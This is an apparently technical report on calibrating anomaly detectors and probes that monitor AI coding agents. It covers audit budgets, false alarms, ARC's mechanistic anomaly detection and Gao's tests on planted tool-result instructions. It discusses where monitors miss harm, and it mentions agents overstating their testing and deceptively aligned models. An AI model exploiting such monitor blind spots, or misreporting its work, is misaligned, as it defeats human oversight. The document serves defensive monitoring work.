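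Flagging a task only when at least two of its actions score above the threshold can reduce false alarms. If false alarms are independent across actions, this rule cuts the false-positive rate over ten actions from 9.6% to 0.4%. If they come in clumps of ten, the rate stays at 1% with or without the rule. The rule would also miss a task in which a single command did all the harm.

### Harmless work that is new

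Everything so far applies to any monitor, such as a probe or a text monitor. Anomaly detectors have a further problem because they flag unfamiliar activity by design, and Axelsson warned designers against including any rule with even a remote chance of going off on harmless activity, including activity that nobody knew about when the rule was written.

Even a perfect anomaly detector would raise many false alarms, because harmless tasks can also involve new mechanisms. Suppose the model uses mechanisms that never occur in the trusted set on 1% of the firm's harmless tasks and on all 20 harmful ones. A detector that flagged exactly these tasks would catch all 20 harmful ones but also raise 2,000 false alarms, for a precision of about 1%.

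A real detector would probably flag some new tasks and a small fraction of familiar ones. Suppose 3% of harmless tasks use a library or tool that is absent from the trusted set, and the detector flags 30% of these and 0.1% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is again about 1%, but 90% of the false alarms come from the new tasks. If the developer then eliminated all false alarms on familiar tasks, the firm would still get about 1,800 a day. If a popular new framework then raised the share of new tasks from 3% to 10%, the firm would get about 6,000 a day.

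Gao points out that a limit on the overall false-positive rate does not limit the rate for each group. In this example, the overall rate is 1%, but the detector flags 30% of the harmless tasks from a team that works only with the new library. An operator would discover this only by sorting the false alarms by cause. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher and colleagues, 2022) argues that false positives deserve the same depth of analysis as true positives.

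More trusted examples would help, since a library stops being new once the trusted set includes work that uses it. But new libraries and tools keep appearing, and someone has to check work that uses them before adding it to the trusted set.

### Matolcsi's objection and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks that harmless novelty is a problem for the original idea as well as for the statistical methods now used in its place. He left because he had become sceptical of ARC's plans, for reasons he explains in a series of posts that begins with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025).

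Matolcsi returns to the diamond in the vault. A robber sends in a swarm of nanobots, which appear nowhere in the trusted examples, to carry off the diamond. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, so the diamond drops back into place. The question is whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone can draw a line with this case on the normal side and camera tampering on the other. He would expect false alarms whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while his colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful, since nobody has an algorithm that could settle it.

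A looser definition of "the usual reason" would avoid these false alarms, but a detector using it might also miss the most important failure. A model that behaves well in training and later turns on its operators may be seeking power throughout, so a loose definition could treat both behaviors as having the same reason. Filan raised much the same objection to Xu's day-50 example.

ARC's proposed solution relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI has tampered with two cameras and someone removes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. If someone removes half the actions of an AI that guards the diamond honestly, a thief may steal the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. A detector could therefore delete parts of a plan and check whether the predicted camera images contradict each other.

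Matolcsi considers this clever but has several doubts. Nobody has worked out how to do it, and checking every subset of actions would take exponential time. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, and then a half-finished plan might not produce contradictory pictures. His last doubt is that the false alarms would return. Suppose the robber tries to tamper with the cameras and an honest AI defends all of them. If half of the AI's actions are deleted, half of the cameras are undefended, so the pictures disagree and the detector flags the honest AI.

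Researchers at ARC have partly accepted the objection. One replied in the comments to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that false positives were among the biggest objections, though Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them. This researcher defended the more modest goal of a formal framework for explaining how neural networks behave, with anomaly detection as a proof of concept that ARC might revise.

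Matolcsi had worried that ARC would have to accept some facts about a model without explanation, and that "the model behaves nicely when asked" might be one of them. In 2026, a commenter who had returned to ARC posted a bolder reply, saying that ARC now expects to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to accept unexplained facts only about data from outside it. This makes it much clearer what an explanation has to cover, but it leaves open how to tell a harmless new mechanism from a harmful one, which is what an operator needs to know.

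Anomaly detection has also become less central to ARC's aims. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour in training, use them to predict its behaviour in new situations, and build those predictions into a better training objective. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Matolcsi puts the chance near zero. In a footnote, Christiano says ARC hasn't spent much time recently on the older idea that training could take account of what caused a good-looking result.

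The 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center lists mechanistic anomaly detection last among the five ingredients of the center's plan and labels it "optional". The center mainly works on estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training the model until that estimate is acceptably small. The researcher still thinks that anomaly detection, if it worked, would solve deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Since the center's work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold, anyone deploying a detector in the next few years should assume that it will still flag harmless novelty.

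### What false alarms cost

If the firm's system blocks every flagged task, it stops about 2,000 harmless jobs a day to stop 14 harmful ones. This is still worthwhile if preventing one harmful task matters more than avoiding about 143 needless interruptions, which is easier to believe of stolen passwords than of a badly written test. Gao weighs the benefit of detection against the harm from false alarms and the cost of running the monitor, but did not measure the harm from false alarms in the experiments. That harm can outweigh the benefit even when a monitor ranks cases well. Gao cites work in which a critic, a model that judges an agent's steps, had an AUROC of 0.94 but could still lower the agent's success rate once the system acted on its warnings.

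If the firm holds flagged tasks until a person has reviewed them, the same false alarms cause delays. The detector flags 2,014 tasks a day, but staff can audit only 200. After five days, about 9,000 tasks are waiting, which is 45 days of work for the auditors and longer than a programmer who needs a fix promptly will wait.

How much false alarms annoy users depends on the rate per task. A programmer who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would see a false alarm about once a working week at a rate of 1%, and about twice a day at 9.6%. Frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system, according to the University of Texas lecture. If teams that account for 30% of the firm's traffic switched the detector off, and harmful tasks were spread evenly, the detector would catch about 10 harmful tasks a day instead of 14. Teams doing new kinds of work would have the most reason to switch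 it off, because their traffic is least like the trusted set and so causes the most false alarms. The firm also knows least about how the model behaves on that work.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Axelsson believed that if precision was low, a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. He mentions advice from security circles that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when guards are used to false alarms. Neither his work nor the lecture includes measurements of how often people give up, so the warnings are plausible, but an operator can't use them to decide what precision is too low.

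*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead. Waiting is reasonable when harm builds up slowly, but an agent can do harm quickly, for example by copying a password file in one command.

### What more auditors can fix

Human auditors help with false alarms by checking flagged tasks and clearing the harmless ones. If the firm's staff audit a random 200 of the 2,014 tasks flagged each day, they will come across about 1.4 harmful ones a day. The same number of random audits across all traffic would find one every 50 days, so auditing flagged tasks is 70 times as productive, even though only 0.7% of them are harmful. With ten times as many auditors, the firm could examine every flagged task and find all 14 harmful ones,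 if the auditors recognise harm when they see it.

The other six harmful tasks never reach the auditors. If the firm assigned another 200 audits a day to random unflagged tasks, it would find one of these about every 165 days. It would do better to lower the threshold, which would flag some of the missed tasks but also cause more false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raised the detection rate to 90% and the false-positive rate to 5%. The detector would catch 18 harmful tasks instead of 14, but it would also flag about 8,000 more harmless ones, so each extra catch would require about 2,000 more audits. With more staff, the firm can raise the detection rate this way, as long as the harmful tasks score somewhat higher than ordinary work.

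Some harmful tasks don't score above the threshold, such as those with exaggerated claims about testing when the trusted set is already full of such claims. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would mean flagging much of a firm's normal work. Extra auditors are little help if they can't see what is wrong with a task, or if the agent has already sent out passwords by the time they review it. They also can't recover the hours programmers lost while harmless work was on hold, although they would shorten the next delay.

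## Setting the threshold to fit the audit budget

When a detector flags 2,014 tasks a day and the staff can audit 200, the obvious remedy is to raise the threshold until the flags fit the auditors. The firm then works backwards from the audits it can afford to a score. Gao writes the problem as a search for the threshold *t* that catches the most harm while keeping false alarms within a budget α:

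$$\max_t R_1(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_0(t)\le\alpha$$

Here R₁ is the detection rate and R₀ is the false-positive rate, both at threshold *t*.

### From a day's audits to a score

The firm counts the audits its staff can finish in a day, subtracts any it wants to keep for other uses, and divides by the number of tasks:

$$\text{affordable flag rate}=\frac{\text{audits per day}-\text{audits reserved}}{\text{tasks per day}}$$

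If the firm reserves none of its 200 audits, it can audit 0.1% of its 200,000 tasks. It then runs the detector on its calibration set and sets the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of those tasks exceed. With 50,000 calibration tasks, the threshold is just below the 50th highest score.

If live traffic resembles the calibration set, this threshold produces about 200 false alarms a day. If the detector also catches 40% of harmful tasks, it flags 8 of the 20, for a total of about 208 flags a day, slightly more than the staff can audit.

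The firm could avoid the excess by setting the threshold from recent unlabelled traffic, since the top 0.1% of 200,000 tasks is 200 tasks whether or not they are harmful. But it would lose a useful warning. If a new version of the model misbehaved in 500 tasks a day, a threshold based on known harmless tasks would produce about 400 flags, which would lead someone to ask why, while a threshold that the firm refits to each day's traffic would still produce 200.

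The audit budget should allow for days when fewer auditors are available. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on sharing fraud cases between a model and human experts, sets work limits for each batch of cases, because work that is balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day. It also simulates some experts being absent. If two of the firm's ten auditors are ill, the firm can do 160 audits, enough to support a rate of 0.08%.

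Audits may also take longer near the threshold. *FAA Framework* (2025) used a language model to investigate card-fraud alerts. On two datasets, the 500 alerts closest to the decision threshold took an average of 8.3 and 10.4 steps, while the 500 clearest took 7.2 and 8.3. If human auditors also take longer on borderline cases, lowering the threshold to double the number of flags would more than double the work. Designers often leave out the analyst's time. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 systems for analysing computer intrusions and found only one that treated it as a parameter.

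Judging a task by its highest-scoring action is crude, but it has some support from research on card fraud, where investigators check whole cards rather than single transactions. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of combining a card's transaction scores and reports that the maximum was the most stable. A weighted average called softmax did clearly worse. In the paper's worked example, a card with two risky transactions, scored 0.88 and 0.87, had a softmax score of 0.88. Adding one innocent transaction scored 0.20 lowered it to 0.74. Harmless actions in a long coding task could likewise lower its softmax score enough that a task with one terrible command isn't flagged.

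A firm with several detectors should set their thresholds according to the share of cases they send to review together. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, reports that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of clean cases, together sent 47% of clean cases to review. Independent detectors would have sent 52%, so the overlap between them reduced the share by only five percentage points.

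Tied scores can also keep a threshold from matching the audit budget. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that sorts an agent's progress into a limited number of risk states and warns when the task is likely to fail. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, the monitor raised no alerts in 25 of 48 test runs, because so many successful tasks had reached the highest-risk state that flagging it would have exceeded the budget. A Mahalanobis distance rarely produces ties, but a detector that counts unfamiliar features could. If 0.3% of the firm's harmless tasks share the top score, a plain threshold produces either about 600 false alarms or none. The firm could instead pick among the tied tasks at random or rank them by a second score.

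Once the firm knows its flag rate, it should compare detectors at that rate instead of by AUROC. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system and tested a supervised classifier with and without statistics about the receiving account. Removing those statistics raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.99 but cut the share of fraudulent value it caught within its alert budget from 88% to 43%. This can happen because AUROC reflects how the classifier ranks millions of ordinary payments, while only the highest-ranked payments trigger alerts.

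### A fixed threshold or the day's highest scores

Instead of setting a threshold, the firm could wait until the end of the day and audit the 200 tasks with the highest scores. Card fraud researchers often assume this arrangement. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues define the day's alerts as the *k* riskiest transactions, where *k* is the number investigators can check. They acknowledge that this simplifies real systems, which raise alerts while transactions are still coming in.

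Auditing the 200 highest-scoring tasks each day fills the audit budget exactly, whereas a fixed threshold gives too many flags on some days and too few on others. Even if every task were independent, a threshold that gives 208 flags on average would give between about 180 and 236 on most days. Real flags come in clumps, so the count varies more. If a customer moves 2,000 tasks to an unfamiliar library and the detector flags a fifth of them, the firm gets 400 extra flags, for a total of 608. Staff who pick 200 of these at random will find, on average, 2 or 3 of the 8 harmful tasks. Picking the 200 highest scores will include all 8 only if they score above most of the library tasks.

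But the system can rank a day's commands only once the day is over. At ten in the morning, no one can tell whether a suspicious command will be among the day's top 200, and by evening the command has run. To stop it, the system needs a threshold that it can apply immediately. The two methods work well together, since the firm can use a high threshold to hold a few commands in real time and use the remaining audits to review the day's highest scores.

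Ranking also changes how to interpret precision. With only 20 harmful tasks a day, even a perfect detector would have a precision of 10% over 200 audits, so 4% is better than it sounds. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues correct for this by dividing precision by the best value possible that day. In their example, investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the 50 fraudulent ones, which gives a precision of 0.4 and a corrected value of 0.8. The firm's corrected value is 0.04 divided by 0.10, or 0.4. The correction requires the true number of frauds, which card companies learn from customers' complaints after some days. The coding firm has no equivalent source for its number of harmful tasks.

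### A fraud team with 100 checks a day

Carcillo and colleagues studied a problem about the same size as the firm's. Their industrial partner processed roughly 200,000 card transactions a day, and its investigators could check 100 of them. The dataset covered 12 million transactions over 60 days. About 0.2%, or some 400 a day, were fraudulent, so fraud was 20 times as common as harm is in the coding example.

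Carcillo and colleagues first tried six unsupervised outlier detectors, including local outlier factor. These scored 32 features of each transaction, not a model's activations. The detectors had very low accuracy, and the team concluded that such methods do especially badly when investigators can check only a few cases and need high precision. A supervised classifier did much better. It scored the day's transactions, investigators checked the 100 riskiest, and the results went into the next day's training.

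This is discouraging for anyone who plans to audit the top 0.1% of anomaly scores. However, fraud tends to resemble earlier fraud, which favours a classifier trained on labels. The comparison is a good reason to train a probe on audit results and split the audit budget between the probe and the anomaly detector.

Carcillo and colleagues got their largest improvement by adding 1,000 random unchecked transactions to the training data each day and labelling them genuine. A few of the labels were wrong, but precision rose by 5.84%. An operator could refresh a trusted set in the same way by adding 1,000 random tasks a day, which would include a harmful one only about once every ten days. This method is much riskier if the model has a common fault, because the detector would then learn to treat the fault as normal.

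### Leaving slack in the queue

A budget of 200 audits does not mean that the firm can comfortably handle 200 flags. If each of ten auditors does 20 audits in an eight-hour day, an audit takes 24 minutes. Flags arrive irregularly and some audits take much longer than others, so a queue forms even when capacity exceeds the average demand. For one auditor with a separate queue, a standard formula gives the average wait before an audit starts:

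$$\text{wait}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times\text{average audit time}$$

Here ρ is the share of the auditor's capacity in use. The formula assumes that flags arrive at random and that audit times follow an exponential distribution, with many short audits and a few long ones. As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, so the wait grows without limit.

| Flags a day | Capacity in use | Wait, ten separate queues | Wait, one shared queue |
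|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80% | 1.6 hours | 5 minutes |
| 180 | 90% | 3.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| 190 | 95% | 7.6 hours | 40 minutes |
| 198 | 99% | 40 hours | 3.9 hours |

These are long-run averages in working hours. Sharing one queue helps a lot because no auditor sits idle while another has a backlog. At 208 flags a day there is no stable average, because the backlog grows by 8 tasks a day and reaches a full day's work after 25 days.

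A long wait matters little if the firm is only reviewing yesterday's work. If it holds flagged tasks until someone has audited them, it should plan for about 160 flags, which lowers the highest rate it can handle to 0.08%.

Zeimarani and colleagues simulated what happens without this slack. In their model, a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and then it goes through. They set the alert threshold so that the alerts would keep five analysts fully busy. With six analysts, 2% of alerts expired before anyone had reviewed them. The share rose to 19% with five analysts, 59% with four and 77% with three. The simulation assumes review times with a median of six minutes, so the exact percentages would not carry over to a real team.

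The timing of shifts had as large an effect as headcount. When the simulated bank spread the same analyst hours evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired. Matching the shifts to the flow of payments cut this to 2%. A coding agent that works overnight for customers abroad could easily create the same mismatch between alerts and reviewers' shifts.

Another rule in the simulation raised the threshold as the queue grew. With three analysts, only 12% of its alerts expired, compared with 77% under the fixed rule. But the fixed rule did better when there were enough staff. With six analysts, victims lost 13% of their money under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-aware rule, partly because the fixed rule also blocked the highest scores without review. The difference disappeared with three or four analysts. A queue-aware threshold is therefore a reasonable protection against a surge in alerts,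 but a firm that relies on it every day will audit less.

### When an audit is worth its cost

An audit budget is somebody's earlier guess about how much auditing is worth paying for. The firm can check that guess by comparing the cost of one more audit with the harm it should avert. An audit of a task with score *s* is worthwhile if

$$p(s)\times H>c$$

where *p(s)* is the probability that a task with this score is harmful, *H* is the harm that the audit would avert if it is, and *c* is the cost of the audit. *H* should be lower if the auditor may miss the problem or find it too late.

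Suppose an audit costs $40 and catching a harmful task averts $10,000 of damage on average. An audit then breaks even when *p(s)* is 0.4%, or one harmful task in 250. At the 0.1% threshold, the firm audits 208 tasks and finds 8 harmful ones, at a cost of about $1,000 per harmful task found. At the 1% threshold from the earlier example, it would audit 2,014 tasks and find 14, at about $5,800 each, which still looks worthwhile compared with the $10,000 of damage averted.

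Moving from the first threshold to the second loses money, which that average doesn't show. The move adds 1,806 audits and only 6 catches, so each extra catch costs about $12,000. The firm should hire more auditors and lower the threshold, but not all the way to 1%.

An anomaly score is not enough to apply this rule, because it gives neither *p(s)* nor *H*. To turn a Mahalanobis distance of 40 into a probability of harm, the firm needs to know how often harmless and harmful tasks get such a score, as well as the base rate of harmful tasks. The calibration set shows how often harmless tasks get that score. For harmful tasks, the firm needs labelled examples, which anomaly detectors are designed to work without.

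Even a score that looks like a probability needs checking. Carcillo and colleagues trained a card-fraud classifier on balanced data, in which fraud was far more common than in real traffic, and only 23% of the cards it scored above 0.95 were fraudulent. The firm can check its own scores by sorting past audits into score bands and counting the harmful tasks in each. The lower bands will stay nearly empty because staff seldom audit low-scoring tasks.

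Blocking makes some of these records harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a fraud team can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approved the purchase. An auditor at the coding firm can still read a blocked command, but may have to guess what the agent would have done next.

The same cost reasoning can be used to assign audits to analysts. If one analyst is better than the rest, *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* suggests giving that person only the hardest cases. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) built a system that predicts each analyst's errors and assigns fraud cases within each analyst's workload limit. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but the nine analysts on each team were simulated.

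### Lower thresholds for irreversible actions

The detector can't estimate severity, but the firm can often judge it roughly from the action. Deleting a database, sending data outside the company and publishing a software package are hard to undo, while editing a file under version control is easy to undo. A list of rules can sort tasks into these two classes before the firm considers the detector's score.

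Setting a separate threshold for each severity class is safer than multiplying the anomaly score by a severity weight, because the score is a distance and doubling it does not double the risk. The firm divides its audits between the classes and sets each threshold from the calibration tasks of that class. Gao mentions a similar option, in which an operator gives each group of tasks its own false-alarm budget, but does not claim to control the rates separately because several groups in the test data had too few cases.

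Suppose 4,000 of the firm's daily tasks include an irreversible action, and 10 of the 20 harmful tasks are among them. The firm audits 120 of these tasks (3%) and 80 of the other 196,000 (about 0.04%). Suppose also that the detector catches 80% of harmful tasks at the 3% audit rate and 30% at the 0.04% rate.

| | Single threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm caught, of 10 | 4 | 8 |
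| Reversible harm caught, of 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Flags a day | 208 | 211 |

The firm catches 11 harmful tasks instead of 8 for almost the same work, and the extra ones are the worst kind. Most of the gain depends on the assumption that half the harm occurs in 2% of the tasks. If harm were equally common in both classes, two thresholds would catch fewer harmful tasks in total than a single threshold, though the firm might still prefer to use two because irreversible harmful tasks do more damage.

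Fraud researchers can measure severity by the money at stake. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) sets alert budgets between the top 0.1% and the top 5% of scores and reports the share of fraudulent dollars caught at each budget. The coding firm could count each irreversible harm as ten reversible ones. A single threshold would then catch 40% of the harm, and two thresholds would catch 75%.

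Weighting by severity can produce many false alarms if the number of audits is not fixed. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that this may happen with algorithms that weight missed frauds by their value, because they give more weight to missing a large fraud than to flagging a genuine payment. Dividing a fixed budget between classes avoids this problem. The severity rules will also make mistakes, for instance when a script that looks like a routine test sends files to another server. OpenAI's text monitor assigns severity levels to its alerts, and according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, no real conversation reached the highest level in five months. An anomaly detector would need a text monitor or a person to judge severity.

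### Random audits of unflagged tasks

If the staff audit only flagged tasks, the firm never learns what the detector misses, so it makes sense to reserve some audits for randomly chosen unflagged tasks. Reserving twenty a day would leave 180 for flagged tasks and would mean missing less than one additional harmful task a day.

Fraud researchers disagree about whether investigators will check transactions just to learn from them. *FAA Framework* says that real alert systems routinely send random transactions to manual review to find new patterns of fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that investigators would ignore requests to check transactions merely because they are informative, since each of these checks takes the place of a check on a riskier transaction. When Carcillo and colleagues gave 5 of the 100 daily checks to random transactions, the precision of the alerts fell significantly.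 But precision doesn't measure how much fraud the system misses, and random audits are good for estimating that. In a study of American tax audits, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) found that making even 10% of the audits random could cut the bias in estimates about all taxpayers by a factor of more than 2.5.

Random audits are poor at measuring rare harm. If a share *p* of unflagged tasks is harmful, the chance that *n* random audits find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so if *n* audits find no harm, we can be 95% confident that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications.

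After 30 days, the firm has completed 600 random audits. If all are clean, the rate of harm among unflagged tasks is probably below 0.5%. A rate of 0.5% would mean 1,000 harmful tasks a day, while the firm's actual total is 20, or 0.01%. The detector in the example misses 12 harmful tasks a day, and 600 random audits would all come out clean about 96% of the time. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the firm would need 30,000 clean audits, which would take more than four years.

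Random audits can find common faults that the detector scores as normal. If the agent overstates its testing in 2% of tasks, 600 random audits should find about 12 cases, provided the auditors recognise them. The firm could also draw more of its random audits from tasks with irreversible actions, as long as it keeps separate results for each class of task.

Complaints can reveal missed cases with less audit work. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI compared its text monitor's alerts with interactions that employees had reported separately, and that the monitor had flagged all of those interactions. Employees report only what they notice, so this is a weak test of whether the monitor catches harm that looks like ordinary work.

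### Auditing one flag from each group

Many flags have the same cause. When the customer in the earlier example moves to an unfamiliar library, that one change causes 400 of the day's 608 flags. If the firm audits 10 of those 400, it has 190 audits left, enough to cover almost all of the other 208 flags.

Security teams group related alerts because they receive more than they can read. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which teams ignored 62% of all alerts. Grouping can also expose a threat that no single alert would reveal. For example, three tasks that each copy a different part of a password file may look harmless until an auditor sees them together.

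It is hard to tell which flags share a cause. *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021) describes Julisch's proposal to group alerts by root cause, and notes that a system can only approximate root causes by looking for alerts with similar attributes. *Carbon Filter* (2024) groups alerts by comparing the command lines that led to them. It limits each group's radius so that its members stay similar, and it matches a new alert to the nearest group's centre instead of searching all the old alerts.

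Another clue from an internal anomaly detector is the direction in which a task departs from the trusted average. In the earlier example with two activations, the cases (13, 7) and (7, 13) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 6.7, but they depart in opposite directions and probably have different causes. Tasks that depart in nearly the same direction might belong together. This idea is plausible but untested, and harmless and harmful uses of the same library could still depart in the same direction.

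Auditing one flag and dismissing the rest is therefore dangerous, because a single clean audit gives almost no evidence about the other 399. Even after ten clean audits, up to about a quarter of the group could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. If exactly one of the 400 tasks is harmful, ten random audits have a 2.5% chance of including it.

The firm can reduce the risk by grouping only tasks with similar stakes. A task that uses the new library and also sends data outside the company should get its own audit. The firm can also compare tasks within a group. They all use the library, so any remaining differences are more informative. The firm should keep unaudited tasks at the back of the queue instead of labeling them "harmless". If a harmful task is hidden among them, the detector may later learn from that label to treat it as normal.

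Grouping helps least with harm that is rare or spread out over time. *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* warns that alerts from a long, stealthy attack may never be grouped, especially if the system compares only alerts that arrive close together. A flag that matches no group therefore deserves an early audit, even when its score is barely above the threshold.

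## Testing the threshold on normal traffic, and retesting it after changes

The invented firm set its threshold just below the 50th highest of 50,000 calibration scores, so that it flagged 0.1% of those tasks. The rate on all harmless tasks may be higher, because another sample of 50,000 would have had a different 50th highest score. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this problem by drawing 1,000 data sets and picking, for each one, the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-positive rate at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. The firm can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 0.125%, which would mean 250 false alarms a day instead of 200.

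### Certifying a false-positive rate

The firm can fix this by setting the threshold slightly higher, and Tong and colleagues prove how much higher it must be. The firm takes the highest action score from each of its *m* calibration tasks and sorts these scores from highest to lowest. The threshold *T* is the *r*-th highest, and the detector flags a new task only when the task's highest action score is above *T*.

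Suppose the firm wants a false-positive rate of at most α, and let *c* be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless tasks exceed. Nobody knows *c*, but *T* is too low only if it falls below *c*, which happens only if fewer than *r* calibration tasks scored above *c*. Each task has a probability α of doing so, which gives a binomial sum:

$$\Pr(\text{true rate}>\alpha)=\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{m-j}$$

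The firm picks the largest *r* that keeps this chance at or below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. With 50,000 tasks and a target of 0.1%, *r* is 39, so the firm sets the threshold at the 39th highest score. It should then expect about 156 false alarms a day and can be 95% confident that the long-run average is below 200.

The highest threshold this method allows is the top calibration score, with *r* = 1. The sum then has only one term, (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives the smallest usable sample:

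$$m\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| False-positive rate per task | Harmless tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A calibration set larger than the minimum lets the firm lower its threshold and catch more harm with the same detector. With 2,995 tasks, the firm has to use the top score as its threshold, and its false-positive rate will average only about 0.03%, which leaves two thirds of the audit budget unused. With 50,000 tasks, the average rises to 0.08%.

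The tasks must be independent draws from the traffic the detector will see. Ten actions from one task count as one observation, because a false alarm on any of them is a false alarm for the task. If most of the 50,000 tasks come from a few customers who do the same job repeatedly, the sample also gives much less information than 50,000 independent tasks would.

The tasks must also be harmless. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of 2,995 has about a 26% chance of including a harmful task, and if that task gets the top score, its score becomes the threshold. Staff can guard against this by auditing the 50 or so highest-scoring calibration tasks and removing any harmful ones. They shouldn't remove strange but harmless tasks, because those are the ones that cause false alarms.

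### Conformal p-values and extreme-value methods

Conformal inference uses the same sorted scores to give each new case a p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define it for scores where low means strange. When high means strange, a case with score *s* gets

$$p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores}\ge s}{m+1}$$

If 24 of the 50,000 calibration tasks score at least as high as a new task, its p-value is 25/50,001, or 0.05%. Flagging every task with a p-value of 0.1% or less gives a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, averaged over all the calibration sets the firm might have drawn. But the firm has only one set, and Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky one can cause too many false alarms for as long as it is in use. They construct adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. These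 are valid at every threshold at once, so they would suit a firm that moves its threshold when the audit queue grows.

Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method, to conformal p-values can also limit the expected share of flags that are false. A flag counts as false here if the task comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, so a flag on a harmless task in a brand-new library would count as correct. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee precision in finding harmful tasks.

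Extreme-value methods try to estimate low rates from fewer tasks. They fit a curve to the highest calibration scores and extend it past the data. Above some high score *u*, the usual curve is

$$\Pr(S>u+x\mid S>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where β sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. Suppose 5% of harmless tasks score above *u*, and β is 2. If the firm estimates ξ as 0.1, it will put its 0.1% threshold at *u* + 9.6. If ξ is really 0.3, the false-positive rate there is about 0.26%. A small sample can't pin down ξ that closely, and the curve can't anticipate a clump of harmless but very unusual tasks further out. Gao avoids extrapolation and sets no threshold at all when the data cannot support one.

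### Four tests with locked thresholds

Gao applied the certification rule to trained probes in four settings. None of the probes was an anomaly detector, but the rule works the same way for any score.

- **High-stakes messages.** The monitor judges whether a user's message concerns a high-stakes situation.
- **Refusals.** The monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything.
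- **Planted instructions.** A Qwen2.5-7B agent reads a tool result that contains a malicious instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. This setting uses AgentDojo, a test environment for such attacks.
- **Web tasks.** An agent works in a customer-management program, and the monitor predicts before each browser action whether the task will fail.

In each setting, Gao compared a probe, a monitor that used only text and other visible information, and a joint monitor that combined the two. Gao used separate data for training, calibration and testing. Before testing, Gao locked thresholds for false-positive budgets of 5% and 10%, each at 95% confidence, and changed no layer, feature or threshold afterwards. Gao also decided in advance that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% of its target cases at both budgets, but no monitor met this standard.

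| Setting and monitor | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms, detection | 10% budget: false alarms, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Planted instructions, main probe | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Planted instructions, joint | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
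| Planted instructions, averaging probe | 100 | 0.922* | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| Web tasks, probe | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

\* Measured on single attempts. The other AUROCs for planted instructions are for whole cases.

The 64% in the first row is better than it looks, because the monitor caught that share of high-stakes messages at an actual false-positive rate of 0.7%, far below the 5% it was allowed. The rate was so low because Gao had only 69 calibration cases and had to use the top score as the threshold. Using activations also helped, since the text-only monitor, which used simple word features, caught 38% with the same 5% limit.

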